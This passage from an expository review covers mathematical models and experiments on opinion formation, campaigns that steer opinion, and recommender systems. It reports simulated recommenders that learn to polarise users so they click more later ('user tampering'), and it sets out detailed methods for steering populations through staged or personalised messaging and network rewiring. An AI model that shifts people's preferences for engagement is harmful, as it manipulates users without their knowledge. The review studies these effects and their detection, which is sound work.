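With J = 1 and T = 0.5, the critical push is about 0.27. The table gives the share of the population that says "yes" at each level of push, depending on where the population started.

| Push h | Share at "yes", starting from "no" | Share at "yes", starting from "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 1% | 1% |
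| −0.25 | 1% | 90% |
| 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 6% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 99% |
| 0.30 | 99% | 99% |

Suppose the population starts at "no" and a campaign for "yes" slowly builds up. At h = 0.25, one person in ten says "yes", and if the campaign stops there, the share falls back to 2 per cent. Just past h = 0.27, almost everyone switches to "yes". If the campaign then ends, m stays at about 0.96, which means 98 per cent still say "yes". Reversing the change takes an opposing campaign of about h = −0.27.

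If h represents a dominant source, this is preference capture that outlasts the source, since the population would have stayed at "no" without the campaign. But the memory also protects an established opinion from any new source whose push is below the critical level.

The critical push falls from 0.61 at T = 0.2 to 0.06 at T = 0.8, and above T = 1 there is no memory. At T = 1.5, a push of 0.27 raises the "yes" share from 50 to 72 per cent, but the share returns to 50 per cent when the push ends.

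*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) derives the same equation from assumptions about what people want. Each person's payoff from a choice has three parts: one that is the same for everyone (h), one for matching what others are expected to choose (J), and a private one that varies at random, with a spread set by T. If the random part follows a suitable bell-shaped distribution and people's expectations about others are correct, the average choice satisfies the equation above. On this reading, T measures how much people's private reasons vary, so a high T need not mean that they choose carelessly.

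Brock and Durlauf also compare the result with what a social planner would choose. The two can differ because a population can get stuck. If h is slightly positive and nearly everyone chooses "no", people would on average be better off if everyone chose "yes", but most would lose by switching alone.

### People with different inclinations

The random-field Ising model gives each person a fixed private inclination φᵢ and, in its simplest form, leaves out randomness. Person i says "yes" if

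φᵢ + h + J·m > 0

This is Granovetter's threshold rule with a push that shifts everyone's threshold by the same amount.

In *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model*, Sabhapandit works through a small grid in which agents respond to four neighbours, each with a pull of 1. One agent has an inclination of 2.9, and its neighbours all say "no", so it switches as soon as the push exceeds 1.1. Its pull on each neighbour then changes from −1 to +1, and some of them switch without any further push. Physicists call such a chain of switches an avalanche.

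Whether a whole population switches in one avalanche depends on how much people's inclinations differ. If everyone responds to the average opinion and inclinations follow a bell curve centred on zero, the critical standard deviation is √(2/π)·J, or about 0.8 when J = 1. Below this value, the average opinion jumps when the push is large enough and stays shifted after the push ends. The push needed is 0.42 for a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.18 for 0.5 and 0.03 for 0.7. Above the critical value, opinion changes smoothly and returns when the push ends, but imitation can still magnify the change. With a standard deviation of 1, a small push moves the average five times as far as it would if people ignored one another.

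Differences between people therefore make a captured opinion easier to reverse, but they also help weak advertisers. Tessone and Toral (2008), in *Diversity-induced resonance in a model for opinion formation*, simulated advertising that alternated between the two sides. In one set of runs, the advertising determined at most one in 200 opinion updates. A population of identical people hardly responded. A moderately diverse population followed the advertising back and forth, because the most receptive people switched first and others imitated them. In a very diverse population, too few people imitated others, so the response was weaker. When the advertising was much stronger, diversity only reduced its effect.

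Real people have different inclinations and also choose somewhat at random. *Sharp asymptotics for metastability in the random field Curie-Weiss model* (2008) covers this case by averaging the tanh formula over everyone's inclinations. A population can then have two stable opinions only if conformity outweighs the combined effect of these differences and the randomness.

### Births, phones and applause

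In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud looked for signs of this model in three kinds of collective change: falling birth rates, the spread of mobile phones and the end of applause. For each, they rescaled the data so that the total change was the same size, then measured how fast the change was at its peak and how long the fast phase lasted.

If people decide independently, a change that takes half as long must be twice as fast at its peak, so the peak speed is proportional to 1/width. When imitation is almost strong enough to cause a jump, the model predicts

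peak speed ∝ width^(−2/3)

Halving the width then makes the peak only about 1.6 times as high, because less of the total change happens in the fast phase and more in the slow phases before and after it.

| Data | Cases | Fitted exponent (prediction: 0.67; no imitation: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in use, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
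| Applause in a Paris concert studio | 17 recordings | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

All three exponents are within one standard error of the prediction and well below 1. (The paper's abstract swaps the first two.) Michard and Bouchaud concede that the data are noisy and no single fit is particularly impressive, and they rely on the agreement between three very different cases. This agreement is suggestive, but five countries is a small sample, and errors in the measured widths tend to make an exponent look smaller than it is, which biases the result towards the model's prediction. They also examined American crime rates, which were no help because every state had changed in much the same way.

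The fits also provide little evidence on whether a shift lasts. Michard and Bouchaud place birth rates and phone adoption on the smooth side of the critical point, where the model has no memory. Sweden's birth rate even rose again in the late 1980s, which they attribute to government incentives. Only the applause crossed into the abrupt range. In audiences of about 1,000 people, it twice ended in less than a second, too fast for the recordings to resolve. That supports the predicted jump, but nobody tested whether the audience would start clapping again once the push to stop was removed.

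### A test on Twitter

Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026) tested the rule more directly, on individuals, in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*. They followed 165,400 accounts in the 2022 Twitter debate on climate change and used retweet patterns to classify each account every week as pro-climate or climate-denialist. The more an account's contacts leaned towards one side, the more likely the account was to be on that side the next week. This probability rose along an S-shaped curve, as the Ising rule predicts.

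However, a model with conformity alone predicted too many changes of side. The fit improved when the researchers added inertia, a tendency to keep one's current opinion whatever others think, and it was best when inertia increased with the number of interactions an account had. Adding inertia also lowered the estimated strength of peer influence. Most people's contacts already agree with them, so a model without inertia counts some opinions that people would have kept anyway as the result of peer influence.

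After a push ends, inertia by itself only delays the return of opinion, while conformity alone can hold the new majority in place indefinitely. From July to September 2022, about 1.3 per cent of accounts changed sides each week. If people switched at that rate regardless of what others thought, a majority created by a past campaign would lose half its lead in about 26 weeks.

The study probably overstates inertia. Each weekly classification used three weeks of retweets, so consecutive classifications had two weeks of retweets in common. Retweets also determined an account's opinion and its contacts, so some of the agreement between accounts and their contacts is a product of the method. The study's external field is an overall leaning estimated from the accounts' behaviour, so it cannot be used to measure how people respond to a media campaign. A better test of memory would compare the effect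 of starting an influence with the effect of stopping it. A field experiment on a feed algorithm, discussed later, makes this comparison possible.

### How long a locked opinion lasts

In a finite population, no opinion is permanent. Enough people may happen to change their minds at about the same time to move the average past the even split, and conformity then pulls everyone else to the other side. Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts a long time but not for ever. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (2011) describes the average opinion as a random walk in a landscape with two valleys.

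The expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. With J = 1, T = 0.5 and no push, it is roughly proportional to e^(0.33n) for n people. Adding 10 people multiplies the wait by about 26, and adding 100 multiplies it by about 10¹⁴. Chance alone might therefore change the prevailing opinion in a committee, but it would not in a country.

An opposing push below the critical level still shortens the lifetime of the "yes" majority. At h = −0.2, adding 100 people multiplies that lifetime by only about 50. But adding 1,000 multiplies it by about 10¹⁷, so in a large population the push must, in practice, still reach the critical level to overturn the majority.

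*Metastability in stochastic dynamics of disordered mean-field models* studies the same exponential growth when people have different inclinations. The result also holds on a random network in which any two people are connected with a fixed probability p. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (2019) proves that the wait there is nearly the same as if everyone responded to everyone, with conformity multiplied by p.

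Such networks give each person many contacts, and the result can differ when people have only local ones. Shirzadi and colleagues recount that when the physicist Ernst Ising solved the model in 1925 for atoms in a straight line, he did not find the magnetic behaviour he expected. By the same mathematics, people who listen only to the neighbour on either side cannot sustain a majority without outside influence, unless there is no randomness.

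### Private preferences and neutral people

In *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences*, Baldassarri, Jacquier and Zocca (2026) separate what people say from what they privately want. Everyone says "yes" or "no" in public, but their private preference can be "yes", "no" or neutral, and it never changes. People live on a square grid that wraps around at the edges, and each has four neighbours. Those in one vertical strip privately prefer "yes", and those in another prefer "no". Neutral people fill the two strips between them.

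The model adds a penalty of 2 for each person who contradicts their own preference, and a penalty of α, the strength of conformity, for each pair of neighbours who disagree in public. People readily make switches that lower the total penalty and rarely make switches that raise it. The barrier is the amount by which the total penalty must rise before the population can leave a metastable state, and the time it takes to leave grows exponentially with the barrier.

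Suppose the grid has 20 columns, five in each strip, and α = 4. The states with the lowest cost are those in which both groups say what they think. But if everyone says "no", the population can stay there for a long time, because the first people to say "yes" disagree with all their neighbours. The critical step is a cluster of 13 people in the "yes" strip who speak up together. Beyond that size the cluster tends to grow until the whole strip says "yes". The barrier is

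2α² + 2α − 2 = 38

and it does not depend on the size of the grid. If people mostly watch their neighbours, and those who privately disagree live near one another, a large population can therefore be as easy to unlock as a small one. In a mean-field model, by contrast, a local group cannot get change started, because everyone responds to the national average.

Very strong conformity brings back the dependence on size. With α = 24 on the same grid, the states with the lowest penalty are those in which everyone says the same thing. The barrier between them is 966, and in this range it grows with the grid's side length, the square root of the population. But the penalty for disagreeing with a single neighbour is then twelve times the penalty for hiding one's own preference, which seems far too high for most opinions.

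The neutral people determine how large each public camp is. With α = 4, the border between the camps can lie equally well along any column edge in a neutral strip. The same private preferences can therefore lead anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent of people to say "yes" in public.

Baldassarri and colleagues prove their results for very low randomness and this regular arrangement of strips, and they leave irregular networks and changing preferences to future work. Because private preferences are fixed in the model, a campaign could leave a whole population saying "yes" for years without changing what anyone wants, and only a survey that people trusted to be anonymous would reveal the difference.

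## The view that a strategic source can steer opinion where it wants

A broadcaster that repeats one message can lose the people it most needs to persuade, because it pulls the listeners whose opinions are closest to its message away from everyone else. A source that plans ahead can avoid this by adjusting its message as opinions change. In principle, it can lead people to a position they would have ignored at the start, if it knows how they update their opinions and nothing pulls them back.

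### A campaign among eleven voters

*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) states this idea as a precise problem. Eleven voters start with opinions at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In each period, each voter adopts the average of all opinions within ε = 0.15 of their own. One strategic agent, the campaigner, can state any opinion once per period, and voters treat it like anyone else's. The campaigner wants as many voters as possible to be between 0.375 and 0.625 when the campaign ends, after at most ten periods. Those voters would choose an option at 0.5 over rivals at 0.25 and 0.75.

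Three voters start in the target range. Without a campaigner, the rule leaves three there after ten periods, with four other voters near 0.2 and four near 0.8. A campaigner who states 0.5 in every period does no better. The voters at 0.4 and 0.6 reach 0.5 within three periods, and then nobody in the middle is close enough to influence their outer neighbours.

Planned campaigns can do much better.

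| Length of campaign | Most voters in the target range at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 3 |
| 2 periods | 4 |
| 3 periods | 5 |
| 4, 5 or 6 periods | 6 |
| 7, 8 or 9 periods | at least 8 |
| 10 periods | 11 |

In the ten-period plan that wins every voter, the campaigner states the centre of the target range only three times. In the other seven periods, it takes a position as far from a chosen voter's as that voter will tolerate. This moves the voter most, because a voter's response grows with the distance to the campaigner up to 0.15 and then drops to zero.

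### Leading three agents in steps

Suppose three agents start at 0.30, 0.34 and 0.44, again with ε = 0.15, and a campaigner wants them at 0.58. If the campaigner simply states 0.58, only the third agent is close enough to respond. After one period the agents are at 0.36, 0.36 and 0.415. The third agent is now 0.165 from the campaigner, so none of them responds, and all three settle at 0.378, compared with 0.36 without any campaign.

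If the campaigner instead stays 0.15 ahead of the lowest agent, all three respond in every period.

| Period | Campaigner states | All three agents move to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.645 | 0.533 |
| 6 | 0.683 | 0.570 |
| 7 | 0.610 | 0.580 |

The campaigner never states 0.58, and from the fourth period on it overstates its goal. This works partly because the agents take each statement at face value and don't remember the previous one.

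Hegselmann and colleagues prove that one campaigner can bring any number of voters into the target range this way if the range and the initial opinions are all at least ε from the ends of the scale. For n voters, this takes at most (2n + 1)/ε + 2 periods. The campaigner draws in the outermost voter until everyone is within reach of everyone else, merges them, and then leads the merged group into the range.

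The group moves by at most ε/(n + 1) per period, because the campaigner's opinion is one of the n + 1 that each agent averages. For three agents that is 0.0375, but for 1,000 it is 0.00015, so moving them by 0.2 would take more than 1,300 periods. A dominant source with a fixed source weight λ can instead move a merged group by λε per period, whatever the group's size.

### Why even small campaigns are hard to plan

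Under plain averaging, the campaigner can just keep stating its goal, and software solves the campaigner's optimization problem in seconds. Under bounded confidence, each statement changes who influences whom in the next period, so a slightly different opening statement can split a group several periods later.

Hegselmann and his co-authors proved the best possible result for campaigns of up to six periods, though one six-period calculation took almost 33 hours. Their ten-period result is also the best possible, because it wins all eleven voters, but they could not settle the cases of seven, eight and nine periods. An evolutionary search with 500 plans over 250 generations never won more than nine voters in ten periods. Planning three to five periods ahead and then revising the plan won six to eight. The search that found the winning plan allowed only twelve options per period, which were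 the centre of the target range and the strongest pull on each of the eleven voters, but this still left about 62 billion possible plans.

A longer campaign doesn't always win more voters. In one randomly generated case, the best two-period campaign won five voters, while the best three-period campaign won only three.

Much of this difficulty comes from having to say the same thing to everyone. A source that can send each person a different message can move each message toward the target only as far as that person will follow. Without anchoring, the person furthest from the target has contacts who are no further away, so the largest gap to the target shrinks by at least λε per step until it reaches ε, and by at least a fraction λ per step after that. With λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.15, a gap of 0.5 falls to 0.15 within 117 steps. The source needs no search, only a good estimate of each person's current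 opinion and of how far they will follow. Personalisation therefore strengthens the case that a source can steer opinion more than better planning does.

### Speed, budgets and links

A strategic agent can also make opinions settle sooner. Kurz (2018), in *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics*, considered a chain of n agents whose neighboring opinions are exactly ε apart. Without intervention, their opinions take about 5n/6 periods to settle. One strategic agent can reduce this to a time that grows no faster than n^(3/4) by detaching small groups, which then settle on separate opinions instead of reaching a consensus.

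Kurz also describes a population in which a strategic agent can hardly speed up convergence. It has two camps of k² agents each, and k agents in between who hear both camps. Opinions take more than k/8 periods to settle whatever the strategic agent does, because one agent has so little influence among k².

When influence costs money, a campaign also has to decide whom to spend it on. Lynn and Lee (2016), in *Maximizing Influence in an Ising Network*, gave a campaign a fixed total of external field to divide among the members of a network. If the interaction strength β is low, a unit of field applied to someone who influences d others raises the sum of all opinions by roughly

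β + β²d

so the budget should go to the best-connected people. If β is high, nearly everyone conforms, and the likeliest dissenters are people with few contacts to keep them in line. The budget should then go to them. In a network of 904 physicists with links between co-authors, the best choice switched sharply near the critical strength at which a population can start to sustain either majority by itself.

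A strategist who misjudges conformity would therefore spend the budget on the wrong people. Conformity is easy to misjudge. In the Twitter study of climate opinions, the estimated strength of peer influence fell once the model allowed for inertia. Lynn and Lee's method also assumes that the population is already in the more favourable of its two stable states. It doesn't show how to move a population away from an opposing majority, which requires a push above the critical level.

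A platform can also change whom people hear without changing the messages. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, looked for the smallest number of new links that would change the majority by moving the median opinion across the midpoint. They used Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with anchoring α = 0.2. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, but approximate methods changed the majority in all three real networks they tested.

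| Network | Members | Links added, as a share of existing links | Links added per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 553 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 548 | 27% | 3.6 |

These are small numbers for a service that constantly suggests new accounts to follow. However, the simulation assumes that people accept every suggestion and give a new contact as much weight as an old one. The Reddit network also started close to the midpoint, so its majority could change with little movement in opinions. On the Twitter network, none of the methods succeeded when the best-connected users were the most weakly anchored, because the users who favoured the target side tended to be well connected and so were easily swayed themselves.

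### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender might steer people even if nobody gives it a target opinion. Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of neutral articles and, at first, 40 per cent of partisan ones. After seeing ten partisan articles, the user becomes a partisan and clicks on 80 per cent of them. Over ten visits, neutral articles get six clicks and partisan ones get four. Over 100 visits, neutral articles get 60 clicks and partisan ones get 4 + 72 = 76. A system that maximises the next click would start with neutral articles, while one that maximises clicks over more than 20 visits would do better to show partisan articles from the start, changing the user's opinion.

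Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh named this problem "user tampering" in 2021. They simulated a news recommender that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. The recommender learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, which made them more likely to click on later ones.

In 2022, Micah Carroll and three co-authors proposed a way to detect such shifts before a recommender goes into use. A model learns from past behaviour how users' preferences change, predicts how a new recommender would shift them, and compares the predicted shifts with ones considered safe, such as those that would happen without the recommender's influence. This is close to the comparison needed to identify preference capture. In their simulations, recommenders penalised for causing unsafe shifts avoided manipulative behaviour and still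 produced engagement. Shifts in real users' preferences are harder to check because those preferences are not directly observable.

Both studies show that a recommender with a long-run objective can gain by changing people, but neither measures how much real recommenders change them. How much the recommender gains depends on how readily the simulated users change. In the example, it would gain nothing from showing the partisan articles if they raised the click rate only to 60 per cent.

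Later work added deliberate steering. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that connects users whose opinions are similar enough, and connected users then average their opinions. A "propagator" uses reinforcement learning to select its actions as it tries to bring the group to a chosen opinion at the lowest cost. The simulations use data from the review site Yelp.

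One version of this model is equivalent to bounded confidence applied to many opinions at once. But the cut-off is a setting in the recommender, not a limit on what people will listen to. A platform could therefore make its users easier or harder to lead by changing that setting.

### What the strategist has to know

The three-agent plan fails if the campaigner slightly overestimates how far people will follow. If ε is really 0.145 instead of 0.15, the lowest agent ignores the first statement. All three agents then ignore every later statement and settle at 0.375, which is slightly worse for the campaigner than if it had stated its goal outright.

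Underestimating ε is a much less serious mistake. A campaigner who stays only 0.12 ahead needs seven periods instead of six to bring all three agents above 0.55, and this plan works whether ε is 0.145 or 0.15. But if people differ in ε, a single message has to suit the least tolerant of them, who will otherwise ignore it.

Rounding errors can ruin a plan for steering opinion. Hegselmann and his co-authors found a plan that appeared to win ten of the eleven voters, but it won only four when they recalculated it with exact fractions. A campaigner who keeps observing people can correct some errors, but not if a group has split and moved out of reach.

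Anchoring sets a limit that even perfect knowledge cannot remove. If everyone is equally influential, the anchor pulls the mean back by α times its distance from where it started. A source that has to stay within ε of its listeners can pull it forward by at most λε per step. The mean can therefore never move further than

λε/α

from its starting point. With λ = 0.02, ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1, that is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This applies to personalised messages as well. Without bounded confidence, the same source could take a position much further away and move the mean more. Leading people in steps is thus very powerful when α is zero and rather weak when α is well above λ.

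Agents that exchange text are harder to steer predictably than agents that exchange numbers. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated populations of 30 language-model agents with different personas. In each round, every agent read posts by four others and rewrote its own opinion, and a separate model scored the opinions from −1 to +1. Campaigns lasted 25 rounds, and each side could deliver 250 messages. Nasim and Fay ran 992 simulations on eight claims and compared each campaign with a run that had the same agents and network but no campaign.

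Even without a campaign, the mean opinion drifted by between −0.15 and +0.15, usually towards accepting well-supported claims and rejecting false ones. On the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the change that a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited to the campaigns. On a contested claim about economic growth and carbon emissions, opposing campaigns with equal budgets shifted the mean by only 0.03 to 0.15.

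The language model that wrote the campaign messages did not always write for the side it was assigned. On the vaccine-autism claim, 97 per cent of the messages meant to support the claim opposed it. On the claim that vaccination has reduced child deaths, 58 per cent of the messages meant to oppose the claim supported it, and that campaign raised acceptance of the claim by 0.21. Another model might follow instructions more closely, so this model's failure to do so is not a dependable safeguard.

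The best timing also depended on how the agents responded to messages. In a matched bounded-confidence population with numerical opinions, both sides did best to spend their budgets late. Among the language-model agents, no pair of schedules was stable. The campaign for the claim gained 0.15 when it spent early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.03 when both spent late. Most pairs of schedules had only eight runs, the confidence interval for the average benefit of avoiding the opponent's schedule (0.042) just included zero, and the agents are not people. Even so, a strategist who chose the timing using the numerical model would have had little reason to expect it to work on these agents.

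## Do people average, ignore or recoil?

The effects of broadcasters, recommenders and campaigns all depend on how people respond to opinions far from their own. People might move towards such an opinion, ignore it or move away from it, and the models' predictions differ mainly because they assume different responses. In most experiments, people who changed their opinion moved towards the one they had seen. Moving away was uncommon and seems to depend on who expresses the opinion.

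### What averaging cannot do

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove that averaging never increases disagreement between people who influence each other. They measure disagreement as

Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link, which is the same in both directions. Each round of averaging lowers this total or leaves it unchanged, even if nearly everyone's contacts share their views.

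The result depends on counting only linked pairs. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the two at the ends hardly listen to anyone. One of the two in the middle listens mainly to the person at 0 and moves to 0.25, while the other listens mainly to the person at 1 and moves to 0.75. Each is now closer to the person they listen to, but the sum of the squared gaps between all six pairs has risen from 2 to 2.5. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can raise the total across all pairs. The feed modelled by Rossi and colleagues can split neutral users who only average in the same way, because they move closer to the articles in their own feeds and further from users with different feeds.

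To explain growing disagreement between linked people, Dandekar and colleagues turn to biased assimilation, the tendency to accept agreeable evidence more readily than disagreeable evidence. For a person with opinion x between 0 and 1, their rule is

x(t+1) = (w x + xᵇ s) / (w + xᵇ s + (1 − x)ᵇ (1 − s))

where w is the weight on the person's own opinion, s is the average position of everything they hear, and b is the strength of the bias. With b = 0 this is ordinary averaging. If w = 1 and the evidence is perfectly balanced (s = 0.5), averaging moves two people at 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55. With b = 2, the same evidence moves them apart, to 0.38 and 0.62. The psychologist Charles Lord and his co-authors reported this kind of divergence in 1979, after showing mixed evidence to people with opposing views.

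Under this rule with b = 2, a person who hears only a dominant source at s ends up at 1 if they start above 1 − s and at 0 if they start below it. A source at 0.7 would therefore move everyone who starts above 0.3 to 1, beyond its own position, and everyone who starts below 0.3 to 0.

In a simple network of two like-minded groups, the population polarizes if the bias parameter b is at least 1. With a weaker bias, it reaches consensus or keeps a stable disagreement, depending on how strongly people prefer their own group. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that associating with like-minded people isn't enough on its own to polarize a society. They also analyzed recommender systems. Two simplified recommenders, which picked an item the user had liked and suggested a similar one, polarized only biased users. A third, which always suggested the most relevant item, polarized unbiased users too.

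### One formula for several responses

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, put several competing rules into one formula that an experiment can test. If d is the distance between a person's opinion and the one they see, the person moves towards it by

r d (1 − c d)

where r is the persuasiveness of the message and c is how quickly its influence weakens with distance. The table shows the shifts for r = 0.5.

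| c | Response | Shift when d = 0.2 | Shift when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Averaging | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Averaging that weakens with distance | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Recoil beyond a distance of 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

The value of c can reverse the effect of a less personalised feed. In simulations with 50 agents, contact with a wide range of opinions led to consensus if agents recoiled only from very distant ones. If they also recoiled from closer opinions, the same contact drove them to opposite ends of the scale, while agents who saw only similar opinions formed groups that stayed fairly close together.

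### One stranger's opinion

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) tested these responses on students in Groningen. In the first experiment, 89 students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one anonymous person's opinion on an issue and rated their own again, which gave 617 exposures in all. The further away the other opinion was, the more they moved towards it, by roughly 3 points for every 10 points of distance. According to the fitted curve, a student 50 points away moved about 10 points. Most shifts away from the other opinion occurred when the two were already almost the same, which left little room to move closer.

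The second experiment added dislike of the partner by letting some participants learn that their partner had betrayed them in a game or chosen to send them an insulting message. It covered 850 interactions among 100 students, in which the partners first saw each other's opinions and then exchanged arguments.

| Condition | Moved towards partner | Did not move | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, after seeing the opinion | 35% | 58% | 7% |
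| Dislike, after seeing the opinion | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| Neutral, after the arguments | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Dislike, after the arguments | 54% | 37% | 9% |

Dislike made almost no difference, but the experiment created very little of it. The average liking score was 57 out of 100 in the dislike condition and 60 in the neutral one. The students also saw no party labels, so the result is weak evidence of how people react to political enemies.

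Measurement error may account for some of the movement towards the source. Someone whose first answer happens to overstate their distance from the source will probably give a nearer answer the second time, whatever they have read. The average shift also doesn't show how individuals respond. If one person in three copied the source and the others ignored it, the average shift would be a third of the distance, even though nobody had compromised.

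Other experiments suggest that people do respond in these different ways. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which participants most often kept their opinion, less often compromised and least often adopted the other person's. Their choice depended on how confident each person was, and hardly at all on how far apart the opinions were. This counts against bounded confidence, in which influence depends only on that distance. But in a later experiment on wealth redistribution, Balietti and co-authors found that people converged more with peers who seemed close to them, as bounded confidence would suggest.

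### Evidence for anchoring

Averaging with a constant weight also fails when exposure repeats. If each exposure closed a third of the remaining gap, ten exposures would close 98 per cent of it, and people would come to agree with almost any stranger they heard often enough. In both Groningen experiments, the second exposure had a weaker effect than the first. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a source weight that falls with each exposure. Two exposures are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

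Group experiments provide more direct support for anchoring. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have validated Friedkin and Johnsen's model in small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's stronger claim that no other model is supported by a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin helped invent the model, so this is not an independent assessment. Small-group results also can't give a value of α for a whole country over several years.

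They also do not establish where the anchors come from. According to the tutorial, an anchor may reflect a group's history, or media may have created it. If a dominant source helped form people's initial opinions, anchoring would preserve that earlier influence while limiting how much the source or any rival could change opinions later.

### When people move away

Guess and Coppock (2020) trace the idea that people recoil from persuasion to a 1944 book by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who noticed a few people moving in the opposite direction from the one a message intended. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought personal contact was less likely than media messages to cause this. If so, recoil would be a bigger problem for a broadcaster than for a friend.

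The best-known modern example of recoil is a 2018 Twitter field experiment by Christopher Bail and co-authors, summarised by Starnini and colleagues. Conservatives became more extreme after a bot exposed them to liberal content. Unlike the Groningen students, they saw a stream of openly political posts, so the experiment shows that such a stream can backfire, but it can't separate the effect of distant opinions from the effect of hearing from political opponents.

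Keijzer and colleagues designed their own experiments to make recoil more likely to appear. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit Dutch users interested in politics, 199 for the first study and 272 for the second. Participants gave their opinion on development aid or tax deals for multinationals, read a short argument and gave their opinion again. In the second study the arguments came from earlier participants, whose party preference was visible.

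Participants generally moved towards the argument, especially when they thought its author was ideologically close to them. The researchers found only weak evidence of recoil, when disagreement was very large. When they put their estimates back into the simulation, less personalisation reduced polarization. This result applies to fairly calm topics, because they avoided issues so divisive that nobody would change their mind. Their sample was also highly educated and included too many supporters of one left-wing party.

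The source of a message can affect how people respond, even when they already agree with the message. In a randomized trial by Spitz, AbuAkel and West (2021), people's opinions hardened when an expert disagreed with them and also when a celebrity they disliked agreed with them. A rule that uses only the distance between opinions cannot represent the second case, because the distance is small. Starnini and colleagues conclude that recoil is far from universal and hard to predict, and that models that include it should explain why it occurs.

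Opinions can also become more extreme without any recoil. In an experiment by Mäs and Flache (2013), exchanging arguments was enough to explain polarization, because people mostly picked up arguments for the side they already favoured. Hobolt and co-authors (2024) had people in Britain discuss immigration on Zoom. In like-minded groups, opinions became more extreme and hostility towards the other side grew, while mixed groups became less hostile. Biased assimilation and directional updating can explain why a like-minded group moves beyond its starting range, but averaging can't.

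### Why clustering on platforms is ambiguous

Platform data cover far more people than any of these experiments, but they mostly record who interacts with whom. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of bounded confidence in such data. They estimated users' opinions from their posts, then measured the gap between the lowest and highest opinions among the people each user replied to or followed. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the links while keeping each user's number of links the same.

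The real spans were narrower, by about 0.6 standard deviations in political discussions on Reddit and Covid discussions on Twitter, which is a moderate effect. A second comparison used random contacts with a similar span of opinions. In 24 monthly samples from Reddit, 55 to 58 per cent of users were closer to their contacts' opinions than this comparison predicted, against an expected 50 per cent. On Twitter, where links in the most divisive debates represented follows, the figure was generally above 60 per cent.

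This supports the idea that people mostly engage with a limited range of opinions, but it doesn't show what happens when they meet an opinion outside that range. Suppose half of the links in a network join people who agree. If people replace three in five of their disagreeing links with agreeing ones, that share rises to 80 per cent without anyone changing their mind. If they instead keep all their links and adopt their contacts' opinions until the share reaches 80 per cent, a snapshot of the network looks the same. A platform that hides users with distant opinions could also produce this pattern.

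Luan and colleagues accept that their data can't separate people's choices from the algorithm's, and they make no claim about how opinions change. They also note that replies may be hostile, so a link between users with distant opinions doesn't necessarily mean that either is open to the other's view. An earlier study followed the Reddit users over time to test whether they updated their opinions as bounded confidence predicts, and found only limited support. A convincing test would have to randomize what people see and then measure their opinions separately from their links.

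### The best-supported rule

For ordinary disagreement, the evidence favours anchored averaging, with weaker influence from sources that seem socially or ideologically distant. Many people will not change their opinion at all after one exposure. There is much less evidence that people ignore every opinion beyond a modest distance from their own. This weakens the predictions that a strong broadcaster leaves large groups unaffected or that a campaigner must lead people in small steps.

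Models of hostile political settings need a different rule, which should include a small chance of recoil that depends on the source's identity and some reinforcement among people who already agree. Even if rare, both effects can matter when exposure repeats thousands of times. But nearly all these experiments measured opinions within minutes or after a single conversation, so they are much better evidence about the direction of a first response than about the effect of years of exposure.

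### Language models as stand-ins for people

Because such long experiments on people are difficult, some researchers simulate populations with language models instead. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network. Each agent started with a positive, negative or neutral view of a topic such as bitcoin or veganism. Over 80 rounds, the agents read their contacts' statements and wrote new ones, which another model scored from 0 to 1.

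The agents usually reached near-agreement, and their disagreement halved about as quickly as averaging predicts for their network. But averaging predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against no better than guessing would, and its typical error was 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale. Groups could turn against bitcoin even when most agents had started in favour, while on veganism they tended to end up in favour. The final opinion depended much more on the model's own leaning than on where the agents began.

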